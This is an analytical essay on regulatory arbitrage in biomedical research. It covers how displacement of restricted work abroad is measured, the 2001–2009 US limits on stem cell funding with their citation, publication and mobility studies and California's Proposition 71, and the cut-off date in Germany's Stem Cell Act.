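# Regulatory arbitrage in biomedical research: whether national bans move work abroad, and whether AI research would follow

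## What regulatory arbitrage in research means and how it is measured

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to carry out an activity because the rules there are looser. Much of the writing on it concerns finance and tax. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats a standard example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company registers in Bermuda to save tax while its business stays the same. Scientists have similar choices because countries disagree about research on human embryos, experiments on animals and changes to DNA that children would inherit. An experiment that is a crime in one country may receive public funding in another. *Research Translation and Emerging Health Technologies*, an article on the ethics of synthetic biology, uses the term "research tourism" for choosing a research location because of such differences. Its textbook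 case is research on human embryonic stem cells, which are taken from an early embryo and can develop into any type of body cell.

The home country is the one that restricts the work, and the host country is the one where the work is done instead. Displacement is restricted work that continues in a host country because of the home country's restriction. Most of the difficulty in measuring displacement is in showing that the restriction caused the work to continue there.

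The size of the effect matters to lawmakers because a ban that moves most of the restricted work abroad drives scientists out of the home country and protects few embryos or animals. If little work moves, the ban does roughly what its supporters wanted. Politicians also cite foreign competition as a reason to loosen rules. According to *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine*, one motive for the REGROW bill in the United States was the worry that strict rules were holding back treatments that repair tissue with cells, and that the country had to keep pace with Japan.

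Whether people move their work abroad depends on more than looser rules elsewhere. The political scientists O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) argue in *Innovation and Interdependence* that a scientific breakthrough speeds up arbitrage when it raises the money or prestige expected from the work, national rules differ, and researchers and firms are free to move. Expensive equipment can keep them from moving, and so can governments. For example, after the Second World War the United States put visa and travel controls on scientists with nuclear weapons expertise. Pollman adds that laws come in bundles. A biologist who moves for another country's embryo law must also accept its salaries, funding agencies and visa system.

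### Four responses to a restriction

Scientists who face a restriction can abandon the project, wait, change it so the rule no longer applies, or take it abroad. Abandonment is the hardest to observe because scientists rarely publish papers about experiments they never began.

Counting experiments during a pause can make delayed research look abandoned. In the 1970s, leading geneticists announced a voluntary moratorium on gene-splicing experiments with certain viruses and toxins. They kept to it for about two years, until the US National Institutes of Health adopted formal guidelines.

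The legal scholar Annelise Riles uses the term "categorical arbitrage" for restructuring an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule in the same country. Pollman cites the example of plant breeders who developed mutagenic crops to avoid strict rules on genetically modified organisms. Breeders make these crops by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals that cause mutations.

Riles uses the term "jurisdictional arbitrage" for exploiting differences between the laws of two places. This is the response that produces displacement. South Korea tightened its rules on cloning research after 2005, when reports emerged that its most celebrated cloning researcher had fabricated findings. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt report that Korean scientists moved laboratories to the United States, China, Qatar and elsewhere in the following years.

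One laboratory can combine several of these responses, for instance by keeping the permitted part of a project and sending the rest to a foreign partner. *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a survey on the shift towards animal-free research in the Netherlands, asked scientists who work with animals whether they would consider moving if they could no longer do that work where they were. Of the 271 who answered, 46% said yes, 23% said maybe and 31% said no. Many in the last two groups added that they would collaborate with institutes abroad instead. The figures indicate attitudes more than they predict moves, because scientists who would consider moving may not do so.

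### Bans, funding restrictions, moratoria and missing rules

A ban gives scientists a reason to leave because, as Skene (2007) explains in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, doing something abroad that is lawful there is normally not an offence at home. A state can pass an extraterritorial law, which applies to what its citizens or companies do in other countries, but Skene found such laws rare. Governments had mostly kept them for acts that their public strongly condemns, such as the sexual abuse of children by tourists and making chemical weapons.

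A funding restriction withholds public money from research that remains legal. A private foundation may provide enough money for a scientist to continue at home, and moving abroad helps only if someone there will fund the work. Funding conditions can also apply abroad. Skene notes that scientists with US government grants must obey US rules on human participants wherever they work, while those with private money are not bound by them.

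A moratorium is a temporary halt, so scientists weigh the difficulty of moving against the remaining wait. Few would relocate a laboratory for a six-month halt. An open-ended moratorium works much like a ban. A partial moratorium covers only some countries, or only some kinds or sizes of project, so scientists can move to uncovered countries or projects as soon as it begins.

Nobody needs to leave a country to escape rules it doesn't have, and foreigners may come because it has none. But uncertainty about rules can also discourage work. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations drop or never start AI systems, lists missing guidance and unclear new rules among the things that slow development. It also describes "regulatory flight", in which organisations avoid developing a technology in regions with stricter rules.

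### What crosses the border

Skene considers an example based on the law as it stood in 2007, when Australia prohibited scientists from making embryos by somatic cell nuclear transfer, a cloning technique that puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, and Britain allowed it. An Australian scientist could lawfully travel to Britain and do the work there. The employer or agency that paid would not be an accessory, because there was no crime. Whether the scientist could bring the resulting stem cells home was a separate question, because a government can restrict the import of biological material, and even the use of data, without restricting travel.

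Researchers, patients, cells, frozen embryos, money and data can each cross borders separately. Skene mentions Australians who travelled to the United States for commercial surrogacy, which Australia prohibited. Collaborators on a joint project may send only an email across the border.

These movements are recorded in very different places. A scientist who changes jobs lists a new address on their next paper, and a joint project shows up in the list of co-authors. Patients who travel may appear only in a private clinic's files. Researchers tend to study the movements that publication databases record, so their figures are of little use for judging the rest.

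### The displacement rate

The displacement rate puts the moved work in proportion to the lost work:

displacement rate = work that moved because of the restriction ÷ work that the restriction stopped at home

Suppose a country bans a technique and all 100 projects that use it stop there. A year later, their outcomes are as follows.

| Fate of the project | Number |
|---|---|
| Continued abroad, and would have moved there anyway | 20 |
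| Continued abroad because of the ban | 20 |
| Abandoned | 35 |
| Postponed | 10 |
| Switched to a permitted method at home | 15 |

An observer who sees 40 of the 100 projects running abroad will report a rate of 40%. But 20 of those would have left without the ban, perhaps because the lead scientist had already accepted a foreign job. The ban neither moved them nor stopped them at home, so they belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Of the 80 projects that the ban did stop at home, 20 moved abroad, which is a rate of 25%.

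The rate depends on when it is measured. If the 10 postponed projects later go abroad as well, it rises to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It also depends on the unit. If the 20 projects that moved are the large ones, a rate measured in money will be higher than one measured in projects.

### The same ratio in climate policy

Environmental economists have used this kind of fraction for decades and call it carbon leakage. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defined it as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. A rate above 100% would mean that the policy raised world emissions. The early model estimates that the panel reviewed ranged from about 5% to 130%.

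Later work gives some reason to distrust the high figures. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pooled 25 modelling studies and found average leakage of 27%. Studies of schemes already running showed no significant effect on international trade in goods, though companies did shift some investment. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* likewise reports that forecasts usually exceed measured leakage. The OECD's *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* estimates from observed trade that leakage offset about 13% of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants.

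Two of these findings plausibly carry over to research. First, companies that invest elsewhere may leave their old plants where they are, and established laboratories could likewise stay put while new ones open in the host country. Second, leakage falls as coverage widens. In the models Chen and colleagues pooled, bringing another tenth of world emissions under a scheme lowered leakage by almost five percentage points.

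The comparison with carbon emissions is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, whereas research projects differ in value and anyone can read a published result. Even at a displacement rate of 25%, the world could still get most of the knowledge if the important projects moved.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The invented example assumed that 20 projects would have left even without the ban. With real data, researchers have to estimate that number using a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the restriction.

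Scientists often move for reasons unrelated to regulation, so a measure of regulatory arbitrage has to separate those moves from the ones regulation causes. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt used the addresses on papers from 2002 to 2021 to track more than 100,000 gene researchers. Of their 262,377 employment records, 27% were moves to another country, whether for family, money, prestige or any other reason. Attributing all of these moves to regulation would greatly overstate its effect.

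Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. An appendix to *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes a well-known example, a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger measured how fast-food employment changed between February and November of that year in New Jersey and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They assumed that without the increase, employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, so subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's gives the effect of the policy.

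The method fills in the numbers missing from the example. In this example, a neighbouring field that the ban does not affect also had 100 projects at home. A year later it had 80, because 20 had moved abroad for ordinary reasons. In the host country, the restricted field grew from 50 projects to 90, and the neighbouring field grew from 50 to 70.

- Home country: (0 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −80
- Host country: (90 − 50) − (70 − 50) = +20

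The ban stopped 80 projects and moved 20, as before. Studies of the 2001–2009 US limits on stem cell funding rely on this kind of comparison.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the two fields would have followed parallel trends without the ban, which nobody can observe directly. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to such studies, treats parallel trends before the policy as a minimum requirement and notes that they cannot be checked with only one measurement before and one after. Where the assumption looks weak, *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (2018) describes a triple-difference method that adds a second comparison group to correct the first.

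Using the host country as the comparison, because it has the same science and no ban, overstates the ban's effect when research moves there. In the example this gives (0 − 100) − (90 − 50) = −140, a loss of more projects than the home country ever had. Part of the error comes from ordinary drift, which breaks the parallel trends, and the rest from the 20 projects that the ban sent to the host. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that when a policy's effects cross a border, the comparison group no longer indicates what would have happened without the policy, and the estimate is biased in the opposite direction to the spillover. The paper proposes identifying every place the policy could have reached and using only other places as the comparison. This is harder for laboratories than for effects that cross county borders, because laboratories may move to another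 continent.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt apply a related design to gene editing. They scored 39 countries on how strict their rules were and found that scientists moved towards looser countries slightly more often after 2012, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made the work much cheaper and more accurate. They estimate that Germany, a strict country, lost about 31 researchers this way between 2012 and 2019. They found no significant change among scientists in an unrelated field, which makes it less likely that the looser countries had simply become more attractive to scientists in general.

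The estimate falls short of a displacement rate because it counts people instead of projects and has no denominator, since nobody knows how much work German rules stopped. It covers only scientists who had published before 2012, so it leaves out young biologists who started their careers abroad. Strict countries also had fewer gene therapy trials and patent applications after 2012, but those figures don't distinguish trials that moved from trials that nobody ran.

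### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Public debate relies on single stories, such as the boy born after a New York doctor treated his mother in Mexico with mitochondrial replacement, which moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg. A story like this adds one to the count of teams that moved work abroad, but doesn't show how many teams the ban affected. Collecting more stories would not solve this, because journalists hear about teams that crossed a border and rarely about teams that read the law and chose another topic. The story also doesn't show that the team would have stayed at home under looser rules. A well-documented case can show who paid, what crossed the border, and which law the people involved were trying to avoid.

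## US limits on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

The biologist James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998. Laboratories keep these cells as lines, populations that descend from one embryo and keep dividing in a dish. Starting a line normally destroys the embryo. Anti-abortion groups called this murder, and for the next decade American politicians argued over whether the government should pay for any part of the work. The United States never banned the research nationally, so the case shows how much research a funding restriction alone can move.

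### What federal money could pay for

Every year since 1996, Congress has added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the budget that covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. The biotechnology company Geron paid for Thomson's work instead. In 1999 a government lawyer concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so the NIH could fund research on lines that someone else had paid to derive. According to Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006), the agency issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000, invited applications and scheduled a review for 25 April 2001. The NIH cancelled the review days beforehand while the new administration of George W. Bush reconsidered the guidelines.

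Bush announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explained that federal money could support research on existing lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. Scientists could not use federal money to work on lines derived after that date, even if a private donor had paid for the derivation. Research with private or state money remained legal.

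Whether Bush's 2001 policy counts as a restriction depends on what it is compared with. The Clinton administration had invited applications but never made a grant, so Bush's policy released the first federal money for human embryonic stem cell research. The NIH (2001) welcomed it the same day, saying that many more researchers would now be able to study the cells. Scientists compared it with the August 2000 guidelines, under which newer lines would have qualified for funding. Most studies of the policy's effects compare the field's growth with how it would have grown without political intervention, as similar fields did.

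President Bush spoke of more than 60 existing lines, but by 2006 only 21 qualified for federal funding. Laboratories had grown all of them on mouse cells, which complicated any use in patients. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, out of about $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. Scientists who used federal money for approved lines and private money for newer ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

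Barack Obama lifted the date limit in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first newer lines that December. The Dickey-Wicker amendment stayed in force, so researchers still could not use federal money to derive a line.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was one of the few American university scientists trying to derive hESC lines, and people cited his departure more than any other in the debate over the funding limits. Vaughan (2012) tells the story largely in Pedersen's own words. Pedersen spent a short sabbatical in Cambridge in the autumn of 2000 and followed the debate in which Parliament decided to allow embryo research aimed at treating serious diseases. He offered his help to Sir Keith Peters, head of the university's clinical school, who replied that he could come and work there. Pedersen thought Peters was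 joking. At the time, he was still waiting for the NIH to decide on an application he had made under the 2000 guidelines.

Early in 2001 the NIH telephoned to say that it was terminating the application. Pedersen's only remaining stem cell money was a University of California grant that matched a contribution from Geron, and he feared that Geron would lose interest. In April he suspended his derivation work until it could move off campus, because NIH rules barred the government from covering its overheads, such as lighting and refrigeration. When the university confirmed his departure that July, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Uncertainty Is Thwarting Stem Cell Researchers*) that he was leaving for the chance to do his research "with public support". He started in Cambridge in September.

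Pedersen had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy that people later blamed for his move. The cancelled NIH programme, the older budget rider and a British offer that included a professorship all influenced him. By 2002 he had £1 million from the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical science.

According to UCSF Magazine, Pedersen's team stayed in San Francisco under Susan Fisher and moved into a former dental laboratory in a shopping centre, where it derived the first reported stem cell lines grown on human cells instead of mouse cells. When a storm cut the power, Fisher could not move the cells to a working laboratory on campus without endangering the university's federal funding, so the cells died and the team lost two years. Under the definition used here, the research that Pedersen resumed in Cambridge counts as displacement, while Fisher's project was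 delayed at home.

Other scientists responded without moving. The Los Angeles Times reported that Lorenz Studer, in New York, worked with mouse and monkey cells while he waited for Bush's decision. Ali Brivanlou, at Rockefeller University, wanted to study human cells but rejected the terms of a contract with Geron and kept working with frogs. Doug Melton, at Harvard, decided to derive his own cell lines.

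A year after Pedersen's move, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported that no rush to Britain had followed. His arrival had more effect within Cambridge, where about 25 research groups with £30 million between them had joined a stem cell consortium that grew into the present Cambridge Stem Cell Institute. Pedersen returned to the United States in 2018, according to the institute's *Announcement of Roger Pedersen*.

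### A shortfall in follow-on research

Furman, Murray and Stern looked for the effect on the whole field. They collected the papers that cited, between 1996 and 2007, any of 16 hESC papers the NIH had listed as seminal in June 2001. Scientists normally cite the discoveries they build on, so these citations indicate how much follow-on research each country produced. The comparison group was 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not apply to RNA interference.

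They assigned each citing paper to a country by its corresponding author's address. Their difference-in-differences estimate is how far American citations to the hESC papers fell behind foreign ones, minus any change in the same gap for RNA interference papers.

| Period | American follow-on research, compared with the level that RNA interference predicts |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
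| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

The overall shortfall was an estimated 35–40%. It was deepest in 2003, at about 60%, and by 2007 it could no longer be distinguished from zero.

The August announcement can't explain much of the fall in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election about whether the NIH would fund the field. They concede that this uncertainty may also explain part of what followed.

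American scientists recovered unevenly. At the 25 leading US universities, the average shortfall was about 33%, and it almost disappeared after 2003. At other American institutions it was 46%, and they had not fully recovered by 2007. The paper suggests that private money made the difference. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, which attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its hESC research physically separate from federally funded work. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, whereas papers by all-American teams fell further than any others.

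Sixteen papers is a small sample, and the yearly figures are noisy. The estimate for 1999, two years before the policy, is 36% below the predicted level, though this is only marginally significant. The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison field. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, object to the comparison with RNA interference because any molecular biologist can use it, whereas hESC research needs scarce cells and people trained to keep them alive.

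When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research with other stem cell research, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002–2003, of about 36%. They distrust this result because scientists could easily switch from hESCs to other stem cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the hESC shortfall look larger, so it cannot explain why the estimate shrank. Laboratories that lost hESC money may have done less stem cell research in general, or the comparison with RNA interference may overstate how fast American hESC research would have grown.

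### A share that held steady

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers about hESCs instead of citations to early ones. They found 1,847 from 1999 to 2010 and credited each to every country in its authors' addresses. The United States had 34% of them, compared with 29% of other stem cell papers from the same years and 34% of papers on RNA interference. They concluded that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American hESC research. Löser and colleagues, who counted only original experiments with the cells, also found a steady American share, at 41% in 2002–2006 and 42% in 2007–2011.

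Much of the disagreement with Furman and colleagues comes from what each study counted. A paper can cite Thomson without using a human embryonic cell, for example if it reviews the field or describes an experiment on mice. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, describe earlier work by Löser's group that explains the conflict this way. The United States seems to fall behind in papers that cite Thomson but hold its place in papers that derive or use the cells. In 2003, the worst year in the citation data, Löser and colleagues counted 31 experimental papers worldwide, of which 14 were American. One interpretation that fits both results is that the few American laboratories that already had cells kept pace, while many others that might have entered the field stayed out for a few years.

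The US share of papers over the full twelve years also cannot show a shortfall that was worst in 2001–2003. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. Even if Americans had written none of them, the US share for the whole period would have changed by only about two percentage points.

The rule for assigning papers to countries explains little of the difference. When Furman and colleagues credited the United States with every paper that had an American address, the shortfall for 2002–2003 fell only from 59% to 52%. The studies also agree that American research had largely recovered by the later 2000s.

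### Why shares cannot show that work moved

Vakili and colleagues also classed the hESC policies of ten other countries as restrictive, including Germany, Italy and Japan, and those of 34 as permissive, including Britain, China, Israel and Singapore. They put the United States in its own category.

| Share of papers | hESC, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
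| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |

Restrictive countries' share of human embryonic stem cell research was 14 to 17 percentage points lower than their share of the comparison fields, while permissive countries' share was 11 to 17 points higher. This pattern is consistent with research moving abroad but doesn't establish it, because shares must add up to 100%. When one group publishes fewer papers, every other group's share rises even if nobody moves.

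Suppose the world would have produced 100 hESC papers without restrictions, divided among countries in the same way as other stem cell papers. In one scenario, scientists in restrictive countries abandon 19 of their 28 papers and output elsewhere does not change. In another, 17 of the 28 papers move, 11 to permissive countries and six to the United States.

| | No restrictions | 19 papers abandoned | 17 papers moved |
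|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive countries | 28 (28%) | 9 (11%) | 11 (11%) |
| Permissive countries | 43 (43%) | 43 (53%) | 54 (54%) |
| United States | 29 (29%) | 29 (36%) | 35 (35%) |
| Total papers | 100 | 81 | 100 |

Both scenarios give almost exactly the shares that Vakili and colleagues observed, although the displacement rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Telling them apart would require either records of particular projects or the world total without restrictions, which nobody knows.

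A third possibility is that scientists in permissive countries wrote more papers of their own. Israel and Singapore each produced about 4% of hESC papers but only 1% of papers in either comparison field. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where researchers said that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. The US policy would have contributed to such papers without any American project moving abroad.

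The table also depends on judgements about which countries were restrictive. Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive. Doing the same here would cut the restrictive countries' share of hESC papers from 11% to about 7%, and their share of other stem cell papers from 28% to about 19%.

The finding that the United States kept its place is affected in the same way, because part of its 34% share came from the absence of German, Italian and Japanese papers. Without the restrictive countries, the United States produced about 39% of the remaining papers on human embryonic stem cells, 40% on other stem cells and 48% on RNA interference. Its position in human embryonic stem cells then looks level with its position in other stem cells but well behind its position in RNA interference, so the choice of comparison field matters as much here as it did for Furman and colleagues.

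### Research with foreign partners

American scientists could also keep working on restricted projects by sharing them with colleagues abroad. Vakili and colleagues report that Americans wrote hESC papers with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, versus 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. They suggest these partnerships may have been a hedge against the federal limits.

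Their own table suggests a simpler explanation. Permissive countries produced about 4.9 times as many hESC papers as restrictive countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the comparison fields. Americans who chose partners at random from the scientists active in each field would have ended up with roughly these ratios. The partnerships may still have helped Americans continue their research, but the pattern does not show that they chose partners because of permissive laws.

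Moon and Cho sorted 993 hESC papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. Most dealt with differentiation, the process by which stem cells turn into specialised cells, and only 94 with derivation, the type of research that needs new embryos.

| Period | US share of derivation research | US derivation papers | Of these, with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 2002–2005 | 14% | 5 | 4 |
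| 2006–2008 | 27% | 30 | 20 |

Over the same years, the American share of differentiation research rose from 25% to 33%. Moon and Cho conclude that the policy held back derivation, which it targeted, and that Americans continued this work by collaborating with foreign partners. Over the whole period, 70% of American derivation papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% for differentiation and 23% for RNA interference.

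The numbers are too small to support much of this. The American share fell from 25% to 14%, but the number of American papers rose from two to five. Ten of the 14 American hESC papers on any subject from 1998 to 2001 were international collaborations, and the proportion later fell to about 40%.

It is also unclear how the 2001 policy would have reduced derivation, since federal money could not pay for it before August 2001 either. The policy did make new lines less useful, because researchers with NIH grants could no longer use them in their federally funded work. Universities therefore had less reason to raise private money to derive lines that few other American laboratories could use.

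### Job offers and actual moves

Papers show where scientists did their research but give little information about who considered leaving. Levine contacted 1,033 American stem cell scientists in the autumn of 2005 and received 365 usable survey replies. In January 2006 he put similar questions to biomedical scientists in less contentious fields, and 1,029 replied.

In *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), Levine reported that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main figures. Levine took the results as evidence that the federal limits were harming the field in the United States.

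Researchers later found much less movement when they used author addresses in MEDLINE, an index of biomedical papers, to trace scientists' moves between cities from 1998 to 2008. Among scientists who moved, those working on hESCs went abroad about as often as other life scientists until 2002. The share of hESC movers going abroad rose in 2003, fell back quickly and dropped below that of other life scientists after 2005. The difference was never statistically significant, although the 2003 rise stands out more when hESC scientists are compared only with other stem cell scientists.

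Part of the gap between the two pictures exists because scientists turn down offers. A laboratory head with one foreign and one domestic offer can accept only one, and can use either to negotiate a better position at home. Foreign universities also had their own reasons to recruit in a fashionable field, so an offer is better evidence of the host country's ambitions than of the scientist's wish to leave.

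The surveys and the address study also sampled different people. Only about 35% of Levine's stem cell respondents had ever worked with human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), while the address study separated hESC scientists from the rest. Scientists considering a move may also have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. But the address study covers few hESC scientists and detects only those who published both before and after a move, so it rules out a large exodus more convincingly than a small one.

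The answers to Levine's other questions suggest why few left. Asked for the most important factor in a decision to move, nearly 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution, and 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Permissive laws abroad may still have had some appeal. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* reports that 21% of junior stem cell scientists would choose another country if they moved, compared with 7% in other fields, but many of them were born and trained abroad and may have wanted to go home.

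A later analysis, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010), found that permissive policies did predict which countries stem cell scientists preferred. However, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora, across biomedical fields, while Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists.

### Proposition 71

California offered scientists an alternative to federal funding that did not require moving abroad. Proposition 71, a ballot measure, authorised the state to borrow $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research. It was written by Bob Klein, who sat on an advisory council at UCSF, where the diabetes specialist Jeff Bluestone had been looking for alternative funding. Vaughan writes that the threat of losing more researchers after Pedersen's departure helped drive the measure. Voters approved it by 59% to 41% in November 2004,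 in the same election that returned Bush to office.

The measure addressed several of the reasons for leaving. State money had no cut-off date, so a grant could support research on any line. It could also pay for buildings without federal money in them, which spared universities the problem that had caused Fisher's team to lose its cells. Scientists elsewhere in the United States could move to California without a new visa, and the state already had many potential collaborators. In Levine's survey, 89% of hESC scientists put California among their three preferred states, and 34% of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were for positions there, compared with 11% in other fields.

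Judging by their addresses, scientists seem to have responded. Among hESC scientists who changed city, the proportion going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back to around 7%, which is typical of other life scientists. Those already in California became less likely to leave. More scientists went abroad and fewer went to California around 2003, and the reverse happened after the vote. This pattern is consistent with some scientists choosing between the two, but the groups are small and nobody asked them why they moved.

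The scientists moved before most of the money arrived. Lawsuits stopped California from selling its bonds, and the state's new Institute for Regenerative Medicine made its first grants, worth $12.1 million, only in April 2006. A loan from the state treasury allowed a second round of about $150 million that August. Universities had begun talking openly about recruitment within days of the vote, and newcomers were evidently willing to move on the promise of funding.

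California's Proposition 71 cannot explain the start of the American recovery in stem cell research, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because no state awarded grants until New Jersey distributed $5 million in December 2005. Private donors, foreign partners and the first NIH grants for approved lines are more likely causes. State money seems to have mattered later. Vakili and colleagues found that output rose sharply from about 2007 in the five states that began funding in 2005 and 2006, while it declined in states that never provided funding.

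Some of California's gain was therefore probably a loss to other states. A scientist who left Pennsylvania or Michigan for San Francisco stayed in the United States, but the address data do not show whether they would otherwise have gone to Cambridge or not moved. Both states had laws that restricted embryo research, and most of the Pennsylvania laboratory heads who responded to Levine expected to leave their institution within three to four years. By 2010 California accounted for 30% of American hESC papers and Massachusetts for 12%.

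California kept building stem cell facilities after the federal limits eased. UCSF had planned its new stem cell centre partly so that researchers could work outside the federal rules. The centre opened to 25 research teams in 2011, two years after Obama lifted the date limit on which stem cell lines could receive federal funding.

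## Germany's Stem Cell Act and research done abroad

Germany criminalizes some of the work that the United States only declined to fund. Its Embryo Protection Act, in force since January 1991, makes it a crime to create an embryo except to bring about a pregnancy, or to use one for a purpose that does not serve its preservation. According to *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, by the German bioethics centre DRZE, the ban also covers surplus embryos from fertility treatment. Anyone who derives a human embryonic stem cell line in Germany therefore risks up to three years in prison. But parliament passed the Act eight years before anyone had isolated these cells, and the Act did not forbid laboratories to import them.

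In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), a public funder of science, to fund a project that needed imported stem cells. Politicians asked the DFG to wait until parliament had decided on the issue, according to the law professor Jochen Taupitz in *The German Stem Cell Act* (2010). In January 2002 the Bundestag, the lower house, considered three proposals. One would have banned all imports, and another would have allowed cells from any surplus embryos that couples had donated to research. The Bundestag chose the third, which allowed imports under strict conditions and ruled out the use of further embryos. It became the Stem Cell Act, which took effect on 1 July 2002.

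The Act bans the import and use of hESCs without a licence. The cells must come from a line derived before 1 January 2002 from surplus embryos whose donors were not paid, and the derivation must have been lawful in the country of origin. The applicant must also show that the research has important aims and cannot be done with other cells. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, issues the licences after consulting an ethics commission.

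### How the cut-off date was meant to work

One stated purpose of the Act is "to prevent German demand from causing the derivation of embryonic stem cells". The cut-off date was meant to achieve this as follows:

1. A foreign laboratory that expects German customers has a reason to derive new lines, and each new line normally costs an embryo.
2. If Germans may use only lines from before a fixed date, newer lines have no German customers, and German demand gives nobody a reason to derive them.
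3. The date must already have passed when the law takes effect, or suppliers could derive lines for the German market before the deadline. The Bundestag set it six months before.
4. Importing an older line cannot cause the loss of its embryo, because that has already happened.

Bush's cut-off date of August 2001 rested on similar reasoning but applied only to federal funding, while the German date also applied to privately funded scientists.

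Taupitz thinks it unrealistic that anyone would destroy an embryo specifically for the German market, because laboratories all over the world want human embryonic stem cells and one line can supply them for years. German criminal law already covered scientists who took part from Germany in deriving a line abroad. The cut-off date added only foreign suppliers who derived a line unasked, hoping to sell it to Germans. Taupitz concluded that the rule did great harm to German research and protected almost no embryos.

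The philosophers Takala and Häyry, in *Benefiting from Past Wrongdoing* (2007), see a gap in the fourth step, because German payments for old stem cell lines may go to companies that still destroy embryos, and so help finance new lines.

The long life of a cell line also affects how to measure displacement. Suppose ten German laboratories would each have derived a line at home, but because of the ban they all import the same existing line. The ban has prevented ten derivations and moved none abroad, so the displacement rate for derivation is zero, even though all ten laboratories continue their research.

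### Moving the date in 2008

By the middle of the decade German scientists were complaining about the lines they were allowed to use. These older lines, like those that qualified for US federal money, had grown on animal cells, and some had picked up genetic changes. Suppliers usually had a contractual right to a share in the results. Newer lines were available without such terms, but Germans could not import them. Taupitz writes that the rule was turning into a nearly complete ban.

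In spring 2008 members of the Bundestag introduced five bills, which ranged from abolishing the cut-off date to banning all imports. On 11 April the Bundestag voted by 346 to 228, with six abstentions, to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007.

Moving the cut-off date weakened its original purpose, because the date deters suppliers only if they expect it to stay fixed. In 2003 a supplier reading the Act would have concluded that a line derived that year could never go to Germany. In 2008 the Bundestag admitted lines from the intervening period, including any derived in the hope that Germany would move the date. Suppliers could now reasonably expect it to move again. Takala and Häyry had argued in 2007 that the legislators could not set a later date without indirectly encouraging the destruction of embryos abroad.

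Supporters of the change tried to limit this effect. Their bill, Deutscher Bundestag (2008), described moving the date as a one-off. They also chose another date in the past, just before a committee hearing on 9 May 2007 that opened the parliamentary debate, so that nobody could profit from deriving lines during the debate. This dealt with a rush in 2007 and 2008, but it could not stop suppliers from deriving lines in the hope that the date would move again.

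Taupitz defended moving the cutoff date. The original Act required the government to report on its experience every two years, which in his view made sense only if parliament might amend the law. He also thought the German market was too small to prompt derivations abroad. If he is right about the market, the original date had saved few embryos, and moving it led to the destruction of few more.

In 2007 the National Ethics Council, which advised the government, proposed replacing the cutoff date with a case-by-case test of whether the derivation of a stem cell line had been initiated from Germany. This test would have addressed the Act's purpose directly, but officials might have struggled to establish why a foreign laboratory had derived a particular line.

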